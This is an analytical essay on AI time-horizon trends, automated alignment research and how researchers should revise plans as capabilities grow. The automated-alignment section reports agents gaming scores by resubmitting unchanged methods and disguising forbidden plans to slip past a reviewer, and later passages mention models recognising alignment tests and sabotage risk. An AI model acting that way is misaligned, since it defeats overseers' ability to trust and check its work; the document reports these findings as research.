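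A reader objected that the game made checking the AI's work too easy, because Kwa ruled on whether the AI had done a task properly when this was hard to check. In the reader's experience, Claude Opus made poor decisions deep in experiments that couldn't be seen in the final results, and finding them used up much of the time saved. The threefold to fivefold speed-up could therefore be too high for the research that is hardest to verify.

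Kwa expected a 200-hour horizon 12 to 18 months after the game. This follows from the two steeper slopes, which take 12 and 17 months to reach 200 hours from the 12 hours of February 2026. The long-run slope takes 26 months, until April 2028. Africa made a similar comparison for April 2027. He projected a horizon of two and a half days if doublings take seven months, four to five days if they take 129 days, and 15 to 18 days if they take 90 days. His figures match METR's only if a day means 24 hours, so the first horizon is about one and a half working weeks and the second is about two and a half to three. He was surprised that these two were so close. In the fastest case, researchers would be managing mostly or entirely AIs by the middle of 2027. In all three cases, his advice is to stop funding people mainly to implement experiments.

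### How far automated alignment research has got

The best evidence for preparing now is that AI can already do some alignment research without much supervision. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single GPU, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

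Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven improvement. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. A separate program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

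According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on every one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest was far from equal, because the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The AI's figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues don't regard it as a direct comparison.

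The costs may matter more than the result of the contest. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so one untested idea could cost $1,200. Five agents, at about $4 an hour each, tested about 150 methods in 48 hours for at most $960, not counting the graphics processors. At these prices, it makes more sense to pay for a good benchmark than to pay an experienced researcher to search for training methods that a benchmark can score.

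An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives a reason for caution. Nine agents worked on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two people had recovered 23% of the possible improvement in seven days, and the agents reached 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on programming. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. Anthropic tested only one method with a simple score, so the failure may not be typical, though Anthropic also noted that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

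The August study got further with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on those examples closed 65% of the gap, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. That is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for scores on Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, and the 65% was measured with the same kind of audit. The released model had much broader training. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

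The experiments also provide some evidence on Nesov's proposal. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. Agents in both groups first read the same published research and relied on it heavily, so the similar performance may not count against steering AI research with unfinished ideas. On flattery, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, and in a single trial without the literature review the result fell from 29% to 21%. The agents seem to need the literature more than they need an individual adviser. This supports publishing partial work, and it also supports the worry that a flawed but popular approach would dominate what AI researchers try.

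Anthropic and Africa disagree about how this will affect the value of research taste. Anthropic suggests that running enough cheap experiments could make up for a lack of taste, leaving evaluation as the main bottleneck. Africa expects researchers with good taste to become much more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. The August results favour Anthropic's view for problems with a reliable score, but they provide little evidence about problems without one, where Africa expects taste to matter.

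The most important objection to relying on automated alignment research is that many dangerous failures have no benchmark, and agents can't train away a behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. After several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

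Cheating is a smaller problem so far. A monitor found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in others it had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Anthropic says that catching them depended on the fact that they tended to reveal such attempts in their reasoning.

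This part of the fourth proposal hardly depends on the trend, because the agents already exist. If horizons stop growing, a team that builds trustworthy benchmarks and monitors can still use them with current models, and only the parts designed for a 200-hour horizon would be premature.

### Measuring less

The last proposal is for the people who produce charts like METR's. In 2026, a contributor to METR's task suite argued that measurements of general capability help AI companies and investors more than they help the public, and that safety organisations should move some of their best people to other work. The contributor expressed some regret about having helped with the suite.

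Most of the evidence is about who uses the chart. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there is one exponential curve to bet on, it is the performance of agents on long tasks, and cited METR's doubling time of about seven months. Press coverage has cited the chart as evidence that AI spending is not a bubble. The public can already see roughly what AI does by using it, so they learn less from the chart.

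Another part of the argument is a comparison between the chart and Moore's law. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that his prediction had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they progressed more slowly than it predicted. If AI companies and their investors come to treat a doubling every few months as the expected pace, the chart could help cause the progress it records. This could happen even if no company trains its models on METR's tasks.

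One reply to this argument is that METR published the chart in March 2025, after the models that established the trend had appeared. Another is that AI capabilities follow from computing power and data, and so depend less on anyone's expectations than chips do. The first point is correct but covers only the years before publication. The second is weaker, since companies buy computing power with investors' money and investors respond to expectations. But the fact that a venture capital firm quoted the chart doesn't show that the chart led it to invest more. Investors could also see the companies' revenue growing, and nobody has separated the two influences.

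The reply is more convincing on the benefits. METR has used its horizon estimates to judge whether a model could be dangerous. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1, it concluded that further development would pose little risk from the threats it examined if trends held. Forecasters have used the same estimates to predict when AI could automate coding. Without public measurements, AI companies would still have their own, and outsiders would know less about how close dangerous systems were.

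The original argument still supports METR running tests that imply how developers should build AI, such as tests of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, because a company that wants a better score has to make its model easier to oversee. METR now does a good deal of this work. Its notes from autumn 2026 describe how models recognise alignment tests, and a monitor that blocks dangerous actions during tests.

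If the trend slowed, the case against the chart would partly reverse. A public chart that attracts investment in AI while the trend rises should discourage it when the trend flattens, but only if METR or someone else is still measuring.

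## Setting a rule for when to revise a research plan

A researcher who finds one of these proposals convincing still has to decide when to act on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, faced a similar question in April 2025. He had recently moved his median date for artificial general intelligence from 2027 to 2028, and a reader asked whether the newest models and METR's latest results had moved it again. He replied that he would wait to see how the summer went before updating. If horizons were already growing faster, he said, that would be clear by the summer and his timelines would shorten.

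METR wrote in its *June–August 2025* progress report only that capabilities "may" have advanced faster than the long-term trend. Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days, compared with 210 historically, but he thought the data also fitted a single jump when o3 came out, followed by the old pace. Kokotajlo then lengthened his timelines after talking to Greenblatt. His median was the end of 2029 in August and 2030 in November, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

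Lengthening his timelines in August was defensible, since someone who had feared a sudden leap should worry a little less when progress is fast but not sudden. But his April statement covered only the case in which timelines shorten, and he hadn't said how fast horizons would have to grow to count as accelerating, so nobody can check the August revision against the plan.

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt set out how he would interpret its time horizon in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?* (Greenblatt, 2025). He predicted 2.75 hours, a little below the three hours implied by a four-month doubling time. He thought a horizon above six hours, two doublings up from o3, would mean that progress was fast and would probably stay fast. A result below the trend would be good evidence against a speed-up from more reinforcement learning. He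 wanted to look at several measures and planned to reassess two to six weeks after the release.

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033. A reader asked whether this was too much to conclude from one model. The 28 minutes by which GPT-5 missed his prediction would not have justified the change on their own. A commenter noticed that the horizon would have been 2 hours and 41 minutes without some faulty tasks, and Greenblatt had warned that a two-hour horizon is hard to tell from a three-hour one. But the result was also evidence against the six-hour jump, as were the earlier releases that year.

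### What to write down

Suppose a researcher plans to spend two years building test environments for AI monitors by hand. Her rule might look like this:

| Part of the rule | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Ability | An agent builds a working environment from a two-page description, with less than two hours of her time |
| Evidence | It does this for at least seven of the ten environments she has set aside |
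| Review dates | The first week of March and of September |
| Second source | Another team gets the same result on its own environments |
| Action | She stops building by hand and works on attack scenarios, if the gain exceeds the cost of switching |

The ability should be one that would make her present work pointless or much easier. "A one-month horizon" is a poor choice because she doesn't know whether a model with that horizon could do her job. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) says it is also unclear which horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecasters now give most weight to coding uplift, where they find it easier to say what replacing programmers would look like.

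If the ability is years away, the researcher also needs earlier signs. Anthropic predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says it is unfortunate that the company made no intermediate predictions, because outsiders have little to check until then. The researcher could, for example, write down that she expects agents to repair a broken environment by the first review and to extend a working one by the second.

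Kokotajlo uses *AI 2027* in a similar way, adjusting his forecast dates based on how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. In the 2026 update, he thought progress was at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which implied automated coding in mid-2027, while a speed of 60% would imply early 2028.

Fixed review dates stop her from reopening the question with every release. If horizons double every four months, they grow by one and a half doublings between her reviews, which is somewhat more than the usual error in a single measurement. Tying reviews to METR's results would be less dependable, because METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models and lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as having no horizon. She should also name one exception in advance that would bring the review forward, such as a result two doublings above the trend.

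### Why a second source helps, and what it costs

Suppose the result she is waiting for would turn up 60% of the time if the ability had arrived and 30% of the time if it hadn't. One such result favours arrival by two to one, but switching projects in the earlier example of A and B required evidence of three to one. Two independent results favour arrival by four to one, which would be enough. Requiring both may delay the switch until a later review, because both turn up only 36% of the time even when the ability has arrived.

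Independent evidence is hard to find. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of forecasting automated coding, based on horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, gave him almost the same date. His uplift forecast starts at a twofold speed-up and ends at a twentyfold one. In it, uplift minus one grows exponentially, since a tool that gives no speed-up has an uplift of one. That quantity must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at his rate of one doubling every five months.

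Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. The three forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. Their three methods agree more closely than those of independent forecasters would, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

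### METR's six-month projection

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used its own chart only to judge whether OpenAI could, within the next six months, develop a model that made AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or one that could acquire resources and keep running without human help.

METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for the new one, which had a published estimate of 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR extended each sample's trend to April 2026, adding 60 days of growth in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. The 97.5th percentile, which only one sample in 40 exceeded, was a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes. METR believed that most other reasonable methods would give a horizon below 20 hours.

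This was deliberately aggressive. With the same 60-day head start, the published estimate grows to about 5.4 hours by late April if horizons double every seven months, and to about nine hours if they double every four months.

METR next considered what a model with a 20-hour horizon could do. It would still fail at least half the time on tasks longer than that, such as reconstructing a Flash video game by interacting with it, and its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long. Making researchers ten times as fast would require almost complete automation of engineering, because reviewing and correcting an AI's code probably takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. METR concluded that the risk was low if the trend held.

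A short projection like this is much less sensitive to the slope than a long one. After six months, doubling every 89 days and doubling every 196 days give horizons that differ by a factor of 2.2. After three years, they differ by a factor of about 100. METR also needed only an upper limit, so overestimating could not make its reassurance wrong. A researcher deciding whether to continue until her next review is in the same position, because she only has to judge whether the ability might arrive before then, without predicting the date.

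By May 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for the early Claude Mythos Preview, so the projection's upper limit of 13 hours would soon have been too low as a ceiling for the whole industry. The result doesn't refute the projection itself, which was for OpenAI's models on the old task suite. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model, and METR tested it on the enlarged suite.

The old suite probably couldn't have shown a model reaching 20 hours either. METR calculated the score of a hypothetical agent that matched the best model on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without seven problematic tasks. A rule needs a test that can measure up to its threshold, or the researcher will mistake the test's limit for evidence that models are still below the threshold.

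METR's conclusion also excluded algorithmic breakthroughs, unusually large increases in computing power, and the risk of models sabotaging work inside an AI company. It relied on statements from OpenAI that METR hadn't independently verified. A researcher who copies the method also runs the risk that the ability she cares about improves faster than performance on METR's tasks.

### Testing models on your own work

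The most relevant evidence for her is how well AI does her own work. To collect it, she can choose ten or twenty tasks she finished in the past year, without knowing in advance which ones the models can do. For each task, she saves the starting files, the instructions she would give a competent new colleague, a standard for an acceptable result, and a record of how long the task took her. When a new model comes out, she gives it the same tasks with the saved files and records the time she spends instructing it and checking and repairing its work. If the model fails, she adds the time she needed to do the task herself.

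Retesting every model doesn't mean reconsidering the project each time. The results go in the log until the next review.

METR's *Progress Report December–February* (2026) calls its timing trials unreliable because participants held back some tasks and ran agents in parallel. She avoids the first problem by choosing her tasks in advance, and the second by logging her own working time instead of the time until each task is finished. She should also keep her solutions private, since a model may have trained on anything she has published.

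A model may fail because of the software around it. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's usual set-up, but less than an hour in OpenAI's own Codex software. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. She should test each new model with good tools and record which ones she used.

Greenblatt has done something like this with real safety projects, as he describes in Redwood Research's post on easy-to-verify software tasks. At first Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a job, but he fixed much of this with better instructions and software. His agents later completed fairly straightforward pieces of projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. The biggest remaining obstacle was poor judgement, including a tendency to consider work good when it wasn't. Notes like these are worth keeping with the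 scores because they show which ability is limiting the work.

A set this small can answer only coarse questions:

| | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible success rate if the model solves half | 24–76% | 30–70% |
| Lowest plausible success rate if it solves all of them | 74% | 86% |
| Margin of error on the average speed-up | a factor of 1.5 | a factor of 1.3 |

These are 95% limits, and the last row assumes that the speed-up on a single task typically differs from the average by a factor of about 1.8. With either set, she could detect that AI had doubled her speed, but not a 20% gain. Even a perfect score on 20 tasks can't show that a model succeeds 98% of the time, so it isn't a reason to stop checking the model's work.

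Comparing two models on the same tasks is more informative, because only the tasks on which their results differ matter. Suppose a new model solves five tasks that the old one failed, and fails none that the old one solved. If the two were equally good, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of all five differences favouring the new one. With five gains and one loss, the chance of a result at least that favourable rises to about 1 in 9. Running each task several times helps separate luck from ability, but it doesn't make 20 tasks representative of a whole field.

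She also can't get a long-run slope from the set, and models will eventually solve every task in it. She should include a few tasks that no current model can do, such as deciding which of three experiments is worth running, and add harder ones as models solve those.

### Revising too often or too little

A plan that changes with each result is probably following noise, especially if each change reverses the last. In 2025, after a disappointing time horizon for an Anthropic model, *tdko's Shortform* acknowledged that this was only one data point but still concluded that the faster trend some people expected had not continued. A commenter objected to comparing Anthropic's models with OpenAI's, since Anthropic's own horizons had risen from 68 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4 to 113 for Sonnet 4.5. By the end of the year, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes.

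Waiting for one more result doesn't always show whether a trend has changed. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recounts that Claude Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's internal capability index represented six months of progress in three. Over the next two months the pace seemed to return to normal. He thought a one-off increase in model size explained the jump better than a lasting acceleration, but cautioned that two data points couldn't settle the question. METR's October investigation then found that Anthropic's models had improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

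Updates copied from colleagues are harder to spot. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He doesn't remember why, but thinks it was at least partly because he spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Other people's views are useful evidence when they know something she doesn't, but if ten colleagues have read the same METR result, their agreement adds little to the result itself. She can write down her own estimate before asking for theirs, and then ask what evidence they have seen.

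Daniel Paleka thinks most people with AI timelines update them on daily experience and social signals instead of data (*Why is AI progress so much more apparent in coding than everywhere else?*, 2025). He guesses that people notice more progress when their work resembles an AI researcher's, because companies are trying hardest to automate that work. He offers no survey, but if he is right, daily experience may lead a programmer to overestimate progress in other fields, while a theorist may notice very little until models suddenly become good at theory.

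The mood of a field can also lag behind the data. According to Wiblin, people were pessimistic about AI in October 2025 even though Epoch AI's capability index was rising as fast as ever. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had reversed the mood.

Repeated surprise in the same direction is the main sign that a forecaster is updating too little. In his 2026 post, Greenblatt says that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both exceeded his expectations, but he didn't consider that much of an update by itself. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again, even after he had seen the first two. This and his own trials led him to nearly double his probability of full research automation by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%.

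If a forecaster's medians are sound, about half of results should land above them, so four in a row would do so by luck only once in 16 times. That figure assumes a new forecast after each result. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reports that four OpenAI and xAI models in a row arrived one to three months ahead of a predicted curve. If the curve stays fixed, one early jump can keep every later model ahead of it, so those four results may reflect only one surprise.

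### While the task suite is saturated

A rule that depends on the best models' time horizons is hard to apply now. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) found on October 6 that METR's chart page listed no update since May 8. METR's November results include longer tasks, but nobody can estimate a slope from the new tasks until several models have attempted the same ones. When METR last enlarged the suite, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, so a researcher should only compare horizons measured on the same version of the suite.

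Horizons estimated from other benchmarks are an unreliable substitute. In one such attempt from February 2026, adding a single model, Gemini 3.1, substantially changed the results. Epoch AI's index is more useful for judging whether progress in general has sped up, because keeping it up to date doesn't require timing people on month-long tasks.

Metavert recommends using the 80% horizon to decide how much work to delegate without review. This horizon is also easier to measure now than the 50% horizon. If it is still four to six times shorter, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about three or four hours, and METR can still find tasks of that length that models fail. The exact figure depends heavily on the choice of curve, so she should give more weight to her own tasks.

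Projects that depend on AI's judgement need evidence from messier, less clearly specified work. Wiblin compares two tests of office work. On well-specified tasks from 44 professions, AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work with thousands of disorganised files, the same model fully completed only about 3% of tasks. He also follows an AI-managed café in Stockholm. It serves coffee, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

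Wiblin says no existing test can show whether models are improving faster on clean tasks or on messy ones. A researcher whose project would become redundant only when AI can handle messy work should check directly how well AI handles such work, perhaps every three months instead of six, because METR's chart may not show the improvement in time.
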